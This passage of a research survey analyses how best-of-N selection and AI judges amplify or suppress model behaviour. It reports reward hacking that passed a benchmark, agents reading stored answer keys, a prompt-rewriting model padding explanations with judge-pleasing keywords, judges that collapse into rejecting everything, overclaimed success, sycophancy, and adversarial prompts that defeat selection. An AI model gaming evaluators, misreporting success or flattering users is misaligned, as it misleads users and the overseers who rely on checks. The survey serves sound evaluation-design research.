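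A proof checker accepts a program only with a valid proof that the program meets a formal specification. A wrong program can still pass if the specification is flawed. For example, if the specification requires a sorting function to return a list in order but does not require the list to contain the same items as the input, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. Someone still has to check that the specification matches what the user wanted.

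Evaluators also need to check refutations and assumptions, as two systems do. *Maestro* (2026), which uses several agents to write formal proofs, has a separate judge for claims that a statement is false. The judge reads the compiled statement instead of its label, and accepts a refutation only if it proves the negation of the whole original statement, including every premise. It also looks for contradictory axioms, from which anything can be proved. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tests for a similar fault by replacing the goal with "false". If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the proof means nothing. In another mode, it searches a program's possible runs up to a fixed length. It counts any violation as a refutation, but gives no verdict if it finds none.

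### Judges that must produce a counterexample

Aksu recommends asking a model judge for a counterexample instead of a rating, because a refutation is harder to game than an approval. Aksu's results come from simulations, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge of this kind. ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model, reads a competitive programming problem and one candidate program, and can run its own tests. It then submits a verdict and, if it finds a likely fault, a short script that generates an input on which the program should fail. Separate software checks that the input is legal and that the program fails on it.

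In an early run, Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by rejecting almost everything. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 to fewer than one per program, and its validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final design, a correct rejection alone earned 0.05 points and an input that broke the program earned 0.75. Training raised the share of wrong programs that the model could break from 41% to 63%.

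A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass if the evaluator fails to find one. On the harder part of ARBITER's benchmark, where a third of the programs were correct, one version of ARBITER accepted 77% of the correct programs, and 22% of the programs it accepted were wrong, which means it accepted about 11% of wrong programs. If only 1% of a model's attempts were right and the same rates applied, about 93% of accepted programs would be wrong. The benchmark deliberately includes near-misses, so ordinary wrong attempts may be easier to catch. An extra training penalty for accepting wrong programs reduced their acceptance rate to about 7%, but it also reduced the acceptance rate of correct programs to 63%. The selection ratio for wrong programs, which is their acceptance rate divided by that of correct programs, fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

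Even so, ARBITER made larger pools more useful. The table shows how often the selected program was correct on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with candidates from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. CodeT is an older method that uses model-written tests to rank programs.

| Selector | Pool of 8 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| CodeT | 72.7% | 70.5% |
| ARBITER, one call per candidate | 76.8% | 82.6% |
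| ARBITER, eight calls per candidate | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| Perfect selection | 81.1% | 86.3% |

Across two benchmarks and two generating models, one-call ARBITER gained 2.7 to 6.0 points from the larger pool, while CodeT lost accuracy in two of the four cases. The gap between the two methods is only approximate, because Deng and colleagues took the CodeT figures from earlier work, drew new pools for ARBITER and did not match the amount of computing.

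These selections used ARBITER's verdicts without running its counterexamples. Confirming a counterexample requires a way to recognise a wrong output, and programming contests have reference solutions for this. In other domains, a designer may need to find a property that every correct output must have.

Running a counterexample is safer than asking a judge to consider it. In one case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero as a special case, although the code had no such case, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The critic had also misstated the program's output. Running the program once with an input of zero would have corrected both mistakes.

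A refutation is also weak if it depends on another unreliable answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) turned a model's reasoning into a program, changed the question, and compared the program's result with the model's new answer. The model answered only 29% of the changed questions correctly, so a mismatch often came from a wrong answer rather than bad reasoning. Mismatches were only 1.84 times as common for wrong reasoning as for correct reasoning. The method therefore promotes a candidate after a match but never demotes one after a mismatch.

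### A judge unlike the generator

Other tests support Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers help most with answers from another model family. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, found that every judge was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing answers by agreement among models from other families gave better results on all seven benchmarks than letting the generating model choose. But that test compared a panel with a single judge, so some of the gain may come from the number of judges.

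Song (2026) compared reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* while keeping the number of reviews equal. The reviewers looked for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus 4.6. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come as much from using a stronger reviewer as from using a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus 4.6 as a reviewer. The study is small, and Song could not verify all of the same-model records, but the results give designers a reason not to choose a weak judge just because it is a different model.

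A judge built on the generating model can still help if it has new evidence or a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that comparing several attempts exposes disagreements between them, and that a judge can spend all its effort on one disputed claim, looking up a source or repeating a calculation.

### Checking a finished run claim by claim

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built an evaluator on this principle. It divides the work among six roles, all played by the same language model in separate sessions:

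1. An *extractor* reads the record of an agent's run and lists its claims, ending with the claim that the agent has completed the task.
2. A *compiler* writes the required checks. For the final claim, it sees only the task and the state of the files before the run, so the agent's account cannot narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass".
3. A *critic* looks for a case in which every check passes but the claim is false, or in which a correct result would fail a check. The system then revises the checks.
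4. For each check, an *oracle* proposes a procedure, an *executor* runs it, often in a copy of the agent's final environment, and a *judger* reviews the evidence.
5. An ordinary program combines the evidence into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted".

No language model can award a pass directly. A crashed check counts as no evidence, and the agent's own record is not enough to verify the final result. The system saves the checks and their evidence as a *certificate* so a person can repeat the checks.

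Sun and colleagues tested it on five recorded runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Selection mattered on only 36 tasks, since each of the others had runs that all passed or all failed. The system picked a passing run on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' score-only evaluator using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The score-only evaluator gave 77% of the runs scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided its choice.

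The gap between them may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Luna does not provide the token probabilities that Kwok and colleagues' evaluator normally averages over. With a model that provides them, their evaluator picked a passing run on about 28 of the 36. The scoring also gave full credit when a passing run tied for first, so a system that had to choose among tied runs might do worse. The test covered one benchmark and one fixed pool of runs, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of work or much larger pools.

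One of the runs had passed the benchmark with an incorrect program. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. For two-by-two matrices, the program used a shortcut that subtracted one matrix entry from the eigenvalue. After trying 4,083 matrices, the executor found one with entries around $10^{23}$ for which rounding made the difference exactly zero. The resulting vector did not satisfy the equation in the task description.

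The benchmark had given this program full marks. Its correctness tests used one fixed random matrix for each size, and its speed test did not check the answers. Sun and colleagues call the program a reward hack. It is clearly a false acceptance, but the fault is a rounding error on extreme inputs that few users would encounter. However, the agent saw a similar failure late in its own testing and delivered the program anyway. Because the benchmark's marks also determined which selections counted as correct, an evaluator could lose credit for rejecting this program.

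The system's six misses came from three causes:

- In two tasks it verified a failing run because it checked the agent's result against the agent's own output. In one such error, it compared a recovered database with the agent's repaired copy.
- In two it refuted the only passing run by reading the task too literally. One program, for example, had imported a standard Python module that the task did not name.
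- In two it could not run the decisive check. One task needed an image model that would not run in the test environment, and every candidate stayed unverified.

When Sun and colleagues gave a stronger model all six roles on selected tasks, it corrected some errors but still accepted the repaired database and refused the extra module.

Checking a finished run took tens of minutes, enough time for the agent to make several more attempts at about three minutes each. But more attempts do not lower the share of false acceptances on a task. Sun and colleagues also ran the checks while an agent worked and sent it any counterexamples. With the checks, the agent solved 129 of 149 tasks from three benchmarks, compared with 108 without them. It solved 30 tasks only with the checks and 9 only without them. The agent attempted each task once in each condition, and took about ten times as long with the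 checks.

### A judge fooled by wording

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own instructions. One language model rewrites an agent's instructions, another judges the agent's work, and the system keeps revisions that raise the score, so it selects among instructions instead of answers. In a system that reviewed contracts, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The rewriting model told the agent to wrap every explanation in stock phrases containing those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

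Rewriting the judge's scoring guide did not help in a separate system for rating code. Over four revisions, the judge's exact agreement with reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. This is weak evidence, because the gain was five repositories out of 54 in a single run and a model had supplied most of the reference scores.

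Wahi recommends treating the judge as an adviser and giving the final decision to fixed rules:

- Mechanical checks run first, and the judge cannot overrule a rejection. They cap each revision at two edits and one new example by default, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works.
- The model that proposes a change cannot apply it, and neither can the judge.
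- Agents run without access to earlier results. Before this rule, some had read stored answer keys, and one set of tests showed a 100% pass rate when the true figure was 68%.
- The system sets aside test cases at the start and shows the models none of them. It records only the overall pass rate.
- Some test cases are *canaries*, which no honest agent can pass. A perfect score then triggers an investigation.

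In about 50 rounds of revision, the rules stopped or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these changes, but they then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The rules do less against the wording trick, because stock phrases would probably also raise the score on hidden cases, which the same judge grades. A designer needs a measure independent of the judge, such as the agent's precision against human labels. Wahi also acknowledges that the judge reviewing each change is a language model with the same weaknesses, and that letting the rewriting model retry up to three times teaches it what that judge accepts. The tests were small, with 9 to 100 cases each, and all the models came from one family.

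### What a veto misses

A *veto* is a check that removes candidates before the system chooses among the rest. Anything it misses stays in the pool, where selection can still favour it. If a tendency has base rate $p$, the veto misses a fraction $m$ of cases, and the evaluator ranks the remaining cases first, best-of-N returns one with probability

$$1-(1-pm)^N$$

If a tendency appears in 1% of candidates and a veto misses 10% of those cases, the tendency stays below 10% of outputs at $N=100$. At $N=1{,}000$ it returns to 63%, the same rate as at $N=100$ without the veto. Cutting the missed fraction by a factor of ten allows about ten times as many candidates at the same rate, so drawing that many cancels the benefit.

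A 90% catch rate among all candidates is not enough to predict how often the tendency appears in selected outputs. If the missed 10% score no better than other outputs, best-of-100 returns the tendency about 0.1% of the time. If they always rank first, it does so 9.5% of the time. The second case is a risk when the veto and the evaluator share a weakness, because the fakes that look most like good work are both the hardest to catch and the most likely to be selected. In the robot study, unsafe movements that the evaluator had wrongly rated safe also became more common as the pool grew.

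The designer must therefore measure the veto's misses among selected outputs, running the complete system with as many candidates as it will draw in real use. Every returned output has already passed the veto, so finding the misses requires a stronger check that played no part in selection. If 300 independent outputs contain no misses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the miss rate. If the designer then adds the stronger check to the system, it becomes another veto, and measuring its misses requires a different check.

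Applying the veto after selection can reduce fakes further, but at the expense of correct solutions. In the hard problem at the start of this section, when a check rejects 90% of fakes before ranking, best-of-100 returns a fake 9.5% of the time and a correct solution 57% of the time. If the system instead picks its winner first and returns nothing when the check rejects it, fakes fall to 6.3% and correct solutions to 23%. A designer might accept fewer correct solutions if a fake does far more harm than an empty answer.

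## Raising desirable tendencies by selection

Selection amplifies wanted and unwanted behaviour in the same way. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, and the evaluator always ranks a right answer above a wrong one. The best-of-N formula then gives the system an 18% chance of returning a right answer with 10 candidates, 51% with 35 and 87% with 100. A 2% tendency to cheat would rise just as fast if the evaluator always ranked cheating first.

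These figures hold only if the evaluator never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers. With 100 candidates, the system returns a right answer 64% of the time instead of 87%. More candidates cannot raise this above 67%, because about a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

### How much of the possible gain selection realises

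An evaluator can pick a right answer only if the model has produced one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model does so. A DeepSeek coding model tried to fix each of the 300 real software faults in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. It fixed 15.9% of them with a single attempt at each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts.

If the model had a 15.9% chance on every issue, 250 attempts would almost certainly have fixed them all. On each of the 44% of issues it never fixed, 250 failures put its success rate below about 1.2%, by the rule of three. The 56% counts an issue as fixed if any attempt worked, so it is the most that selection could achieve, and a system that has to submit one attempt would reach it only with a perfect evaluator.

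To measure an evaluator against this ceiling, a designer needs three scores on the same pool of candidates: the average score of a single attempt, the score of the attempts the evaluator selects, and the score with a perfect choice. The share of the possible gain that selection realises is

$$\frac{\text{selected}-\text{single}}{\text{perfect}-\text{single}}$$

Kwok and colleagues report all three for their evaluator on two benchmarks.

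| Benchmark and pool | Single attempt | Selected | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench V2, which has 89 tasks, selection solved three more tasks out of a possible eight. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the pool combined attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Opus, the best single model, would have scored 76.8% alone, and selection beat it by only 1.4 points, or seven issues.

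The gain was larger where single attempts failed more often. With 20 attempts from a weaker set-up on each Terminal-Bench task, selection raised the score from 52.6% to 67.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, it raised the score from 23.5% to 33.0%, while an ordinary judge that scored each candidate separately reached 29.7%.

The evaluator's choices are imperfect because it often misranks a pair of attempts. Kwok and colleagues measured how often it scored a successful attempt above a failed one on the same task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judging model, a finer scoring scale raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 judgements instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Scoring three criteria separately (meeting the specification, producing the right output and avoiding errors) gave an accuracy of 78.3%.

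One task required an agent to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the two outputs. The failed attempt stopped waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and compared against that. Gemini usually identified this problem in its written reasoning but described it as minor. When it gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the successful attempt scored higher in 12 of 100 trials and the two tied in the other 88. Breaking ties at random would have picked the successful attempt 56 times on average. On the finer scale, the successful attempt scored higher in 77 trials, but the failed attempt scored higher in the other 23.

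Comparing every pair in a pool of 20 is expensive, so Kwok and colleagues developed a cheaper tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any preference the judge has for one position.
2. Take the $k$ candidates with the best results as *pivots*.
3. Compare every other candidate with the pivots, and the pivots with each other.
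4. Return the candidate with the best average result.

The tournament with one pivot scored 65.8% using 2,570 comparisons, while comparing all pairs scored 67.4% using 13,111. The tournament therefore achieved about 89% of the gain with a fifth of the comparisons.

Evaluators that can run a program may achieve a larger share of the possible gain. By the same measure, ARBITER, the judge that Deng and colleagues trained to find inputs that break a program, achieved 71% of that gain with 8 candidates and 82% with 64. But its candidates were short competition programs, and terminal tasks are longer and harder to check. In all these results, success means passing the benchmark's own tests, so a wrong program that passes counts as correct.

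### Selecting against sycophancy

It is harder to score whether an answer is honest than whether a program works. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how selection affects *sycophancy*, which means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. Their evaluator was the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A preference model is a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer.

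For the first experiment, they drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness, and applied best-of-N with N from 1 to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- *Feedback sycophancy* is how much more positive the model is about an argument when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- *Answer sycophancy* is how much the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
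- *Mimicry sycophancy* is how often the model repeats a user's wrong attribution of a poem without correcting it.

They also ran best-of-N with the same preference model but added an exchange to the start of the conversation it scored. In that exchange, the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed.

Selecting responses with the ordinary preference model reduced two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy, answer and mimicry sycophancy. Selecting with the version prompted to favor truthful responses consistently produced still less sycophantic responses, so the ordinary model did not penalize sycophancy as strongly as it could have.

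Feedback and mimicry sycophancy both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the same preference model, whereas selection had reduced mimicry. The starting models and prompts differed, so the comparison does not show that training itself caused the reversal. The different results still show that a best-of-N test with an evaluator cannot replace a test of the model trained against that evaluator.

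The data used to train such evaluators helps explain the mixed results. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. An evaluator trained on such data rewards both agreement and truth, so the effect of selection depends on whether the highest-scoring answers agree with the user, are truthful, or both.

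### Persuasive answers to hard misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues then made the problem harder, using 266 misconceptions sorted into eight levels of difficulty. A misconception counted as harder if Claude 2 rated it more likely to be true. In each test, a user stated one of the misconceptions and asked for a comment.

The first comparison used prewritten answers. An earlier preference model had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 drafts. Claude 2's preference model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually ranked a correction that also explained the mistake higher, but chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The different results for the two corrections suggest that the model rewarded explanation at least as much as truth. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections,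 but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

In the second test, they instructed the helpful version of Claude 1.3 to write sycophantic answers, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and selected one. Claude 2 checked whether each answer refuted the misconception. Selecting with the ordinary preference model reduced sycophancy. Selecting with the version prompted for truth reduced it somewhat more, and selecting with a perfect evaluator, which always prefers a truthful answer, reduced it much more. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected by the ordinary preference model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by the perfect evaluator.

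These two percentages show how much of the sycophancy comes from the generator and how much from the evaluator. A perfect evaluator returns a sycophantic answer only if the pool contains no truthful one, so on about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers contradicted the user. The base rate of truthful answers on those misconceptions is therefore below about 0.07%. On another half, the pool contained a truthful answer, but the preference model ranked a sycophantic one higher. A better evaluator could fix these cases, but the quarter with no truthful answers would need a different prompt or model.

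An evaluator that favours truth on average can still usually select a sycophantic answer when truthful ones are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is truthful, the rest are sycophantic, and scores follow a normal distribution, with truthful answers averaging two standard deviations higher. A pool of 4,096 answers contains about four truthful ones. The best of these typically scores about 3.0 standard deviations above the sycophantic average, while the best sycophantic answer scores about 3.6. A truthful answer is selected only about one time in five, whereas a perfect evaluator would select one 98% of the time.

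The later covariance result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes it possible to predict the direction of the change from how common sycophantic answers are among the highest-scoring answers. For best-of-32, the top few percent of scores matter most, and for best-of-4,096, the top few hundredths of a percent. The experiments on misleading web agents in *Gaming the Judge* agree with the result for the prompted preference model, since warning the judge again helped but didn't solve the problem. Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 are long out of date, so their percentages are weak evidence about current evaluators, and a designer would have to repeat the comparison on a saved pool of answers.

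### How quickly a correct evaluator removes bad outputs

Selection can also raise good behaviour that is already common, by removing the rare exceptions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyse this case mathematically. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. If the evaluator ranks every good answer above every bad one, best-of-n returns a bad answer only when all n candidates are bad. With $w$ for the probability that a single answer comes from the ill-behaved component, this happens with probability

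$$w^n$$

If 10% of single answers are bad, selecting from two candidates lowers the rate to 1%, and selecting from four lowers it to 0.01%. Because the rate falls exponentially with the number of candidates, a few are enough. By contrast, raising a 2% behaviour to 87% took 100 candidates.

The weight $w$ depends on the prompt, however, and an attacker can choose the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt, and let $P_-(s)$ and $P_+(s)$ be the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components would themselves write the prompt $s$. Then

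$$w=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}$$

A prompt that resembles the ill-behaved component's own text makes $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ small, which pushes $w$ towards 1. Wolf and colleagues assume that the KL divergence between the two components is at least $\beta$ per sentence. Under this assumption, an attacker can find a prompt in which each sentence shrinks the ratio by a factor of at least $e^\beta$.

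They prove that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to bring the average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved component's, even under best-of-n:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4+\log n\right)$$

Choosing among $n$ candidates forces an attacker to write only $\log n/\beta$ more sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at between 5 and 20 in the Llama models they studied. At those values, best-of-100 would add less than one sentence to the attack, and best-of-1,000,000 fewer than three. The exponential protection disappears because once 99.9% of answers are bad, all 100 candidates are bad about 90% of the time.

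The theorem assumes that a model is a mixture of two clearly different components, which real models may only resemble. To estimate $\beta$, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned models on either good or bad statements and used them as stand-ins for the components. Their experiments tested whether prompts shift a model's behaviour, so only the proof supports the best-of-n result.

The evaluator's mistakes matter even without an attacker. Suppose again that 10% of answers are bad, but that the evaluator mistakenly scores 1% of the bad answers above every good one. The table compares this evaluator with a perfect one.

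| Candidates | Bad answers returned, perfect evaluator | Bad answers returned, evaluator sometimes fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 100 | under 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.0001% | 63% |

With the imperfect evaluator, three candidates give the best result, and about 105 give a result no better than one. Drawing very few candidates is therefore best if selection is only meant to remove occasional bad answers. The same system cannot also raise a behaviour from 2% to 87%, because that takes enough candidates to include bad answers that fool the evaluator.

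### Better working habits from choosing at every turn

When a selector chooses among proposed actions at every turn, it can raise good working habits that would be hard to judge from a finished result. Bhandari and colleagues prove a condition under which this improves an agent's average success. Let $A(s,a)$ be the *advantage* of action $a$ in situation $s$. This is the change in expected reward if the agent takes that action and then continues without selection, compared with continuing without selection from the start. The system does at least as well as the unselected agent if

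$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right]\ge 0$$

where the average covers the actions the selector chooses in the situations that the agent reaches under selection. The selector can make many poor choices as long as the good ones outweigh them. But the condition concerns average success only, so an unwanted tendency could still become more common while the system improves.

To see which habits changed, Bhandari and colleagues had a language model read 360 records of attempts at 36 tasks and flag 28 kinds of bad behaviour. The model was not told whether each attempt had succeeded. The table shows the share of attempts with each of five of these behaviours, for no selection, four proposals per turn and eight proposals per turn.

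| Fault | K2-Horizon, the stronger model | Qwen3.6, the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying without diagnosing the error | 17% → 6% → 6% | 44% → 22% → 22% |
| Ignoring instructions | 17% → 8% → 13% | 36% → 24% → 20% |
| Insufficient testing | 11% → 13% → 7% | 49% → 30% → 30% |
| Writing tests that cannot fail | 18% → 18% → 23% | 58% → 44% → 41% |
| Overclaiming results | 28% → 31% → 30% | 69% → 56% → 50% |

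Selection cut careless retries by roughly half in the weaker model and by almost two-thirds in the stronger one. Testing improved only in the weaker model, which had more room to improve. Of the 112 comparisons in the full set, 19 were statistically significant, compared with about six expected by chance. One of the 19 was a change for the worse, in which K2-Horizon misunderstood the goal slightly more often with eight proposals.

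The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Bhandari and colleagues picked the 36 tasks because K2-Horizon without selection had failed each at least once in four attempts. Its unselected attempts therefore include some bad luck that its selected attempts do not, which exaggerates the benefit of selection for K2-Horizon. Qwen3.6 ran on the same tasks, but its results were not used to choose them. Second, the judge and one of the two selectors were different versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the judge may have favored actions that a similar model had chosen.

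Some of the improvement remains among failed attempts, where a successful ending cannot have influenced the judge. Failed K2-Horizon attempts averaged 2.7 faults with selection and 3.9 without it, and failed Qwen3.6 attempts averaged 6.8 and 8.9. In the failed Qwen3.6 attempts, careless retries fell from 50% to 26% with selection, and tests that cannot fail fell from 65% to 47%. The tasks that still fail under selection may differ from those that fail without it, so this check is also imperfect.

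Selection also helped K2-Horizon finish its attempts and Qwen3.6 finish correctly. Without selection, K2-Horizon ran out of room for its working history in 4.2% of attempts. Selection nearly eliminated these failures, but its wrong submissions stayed at about 20%. With eight proposals, Qwen3.6's wrong submissions fell from 45% to 35%.

Kwok and colleagues found similar gains when their evaluator chose among actions. Going from one proposed action per step to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of tasks that agents complete with tools, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

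### Good traits that the evaluator cannot see

Selection can amplify good tendencies as it does bad ones, but only when the evaluator rewards them. Suppose 5% of a coding model's correct solutions also protect the user against malicious input, and the visible tests never check for this. If these solutions pass as often as the others, the selection ratio is 1 and their share stays at 5%. A designer who expects more sampling to improve the code in general would get code that is better only at passing the tests.

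Selection can also make an unmeasured trait more or less common when the trait is correlated with something the evaluator measures. If the protective code sometimes contains bugs, so that solutions with it pass 40% of the time and the others 50%, the trait falls from 5% of all solutions to 4% of accepted ones. If solutions with protective code also tend to be more careful in other ways, and pass twice as often as the others, it rises to 9.5%. A tie-break that favours short code would reduce the trait more than the bugs do, since protection makes a solution longer.

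Selection can raise desirable tendencies even when nobody planned it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026), reward hacking fell from 55% of test cases to 39% and then 32% along the lineage of selected agents.

To make a trait more common, a designer has to make the score depend on it. For the protective code, the simplest way is to add a malicious input to the tests. If 5% of otherwise acceptable solutions pass the new test, the system needs about 20 times as many attempts, but every solution it accepts has the protection the test checks for.

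### When an honest admission scores badly

Selection can make some good behaviour rarer. Suppose a task is impossible, and a model admits this in 90% of attempts and falsely claims success in the other 10%. A system that draws 20 attempts and prefers any that claims success returns a false claim 88% of the time, because it returns an admission only if all 20 attempts admit failure. With five attempts, it returns a false claim 41% of the time.

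Here the exponential suppression that Wolf and colleagues describe works against the user. The evaluator ranks admissions below claims, so selection removes admissions as fast as a correct evaluator would remove bad answers. Honesty in most attempts gives little protection, because the evaluator will choose one false claim over nine honest attempts.

Most systems receive both possible and impossible tasks, which makes the damage harder to notice. Suppose a fifth of tasks are impossible, as above. On the rest, the model succeeds and says so in 50% of attempts, falsely claims success in 5% and admits failure in 45%. Making 20 attempts at each task and picking at random among those that claim success changes the results as follows.

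| Result for the user | Single call | Best-of-20 by claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| True claim of success | 40% | 73% |
| False claim of success | 6% | 25% |
| Admission of failure | 54% | 2% |

The system solves many more tasks, so an operator who tracked completed work would call it an improvement. But it makes four times as many false claims, and its claims of success are true only 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a single call. It also almost never tells users that a task failed.

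These figures come from arithmetic, and the closest experimental evidence is the overclaiming row in Bhandari and colleagues' results. Selection reduced overclaiming by up to 19 points in Qwen3.6 but did not reduce it in K2-Horizon, even with a selector instructed to look for genuine progress. The small increases for K2-Horizon could easily be due to chance. The experiment does not test the worst case, because the selector judged actions in progress and was not told to prefer claims of success. It does suggest that better working habits do not necessarily lead to more honest reports.

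A designer can have the evaluator rank independently confirmed successes first, admissions of failure second and unconfirmed claims of success last. On the impossible task, the system then returns a false claim only if the check wrongly confirms one. If the check catches 90% of false claims, best-of-20 returns one 18% of the time instead of 88%. If it catches 99%, the figure is 2%. On possible tasks, the system still returns a confirmed success whenever the pool contains one.

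The number of attempts that admit failure is also useful information, which selection normally discards. In the example, about 18 of 20 attempts admit failure on an impossible task, compared with about 9 of 20 on a possible one. Warning the user whenever at least 14 attempts admit failure would catch nearly every impossible task and wrongly flag about 2% of the others. Real tasks vary more than those in the example, and a task that the model solves once in 20 attempts would trigger the same warning. Such tasks are a main reason to draw many candidates, so the system should show the number of admissions beside the selected answer instead of using it to withhold the answer.
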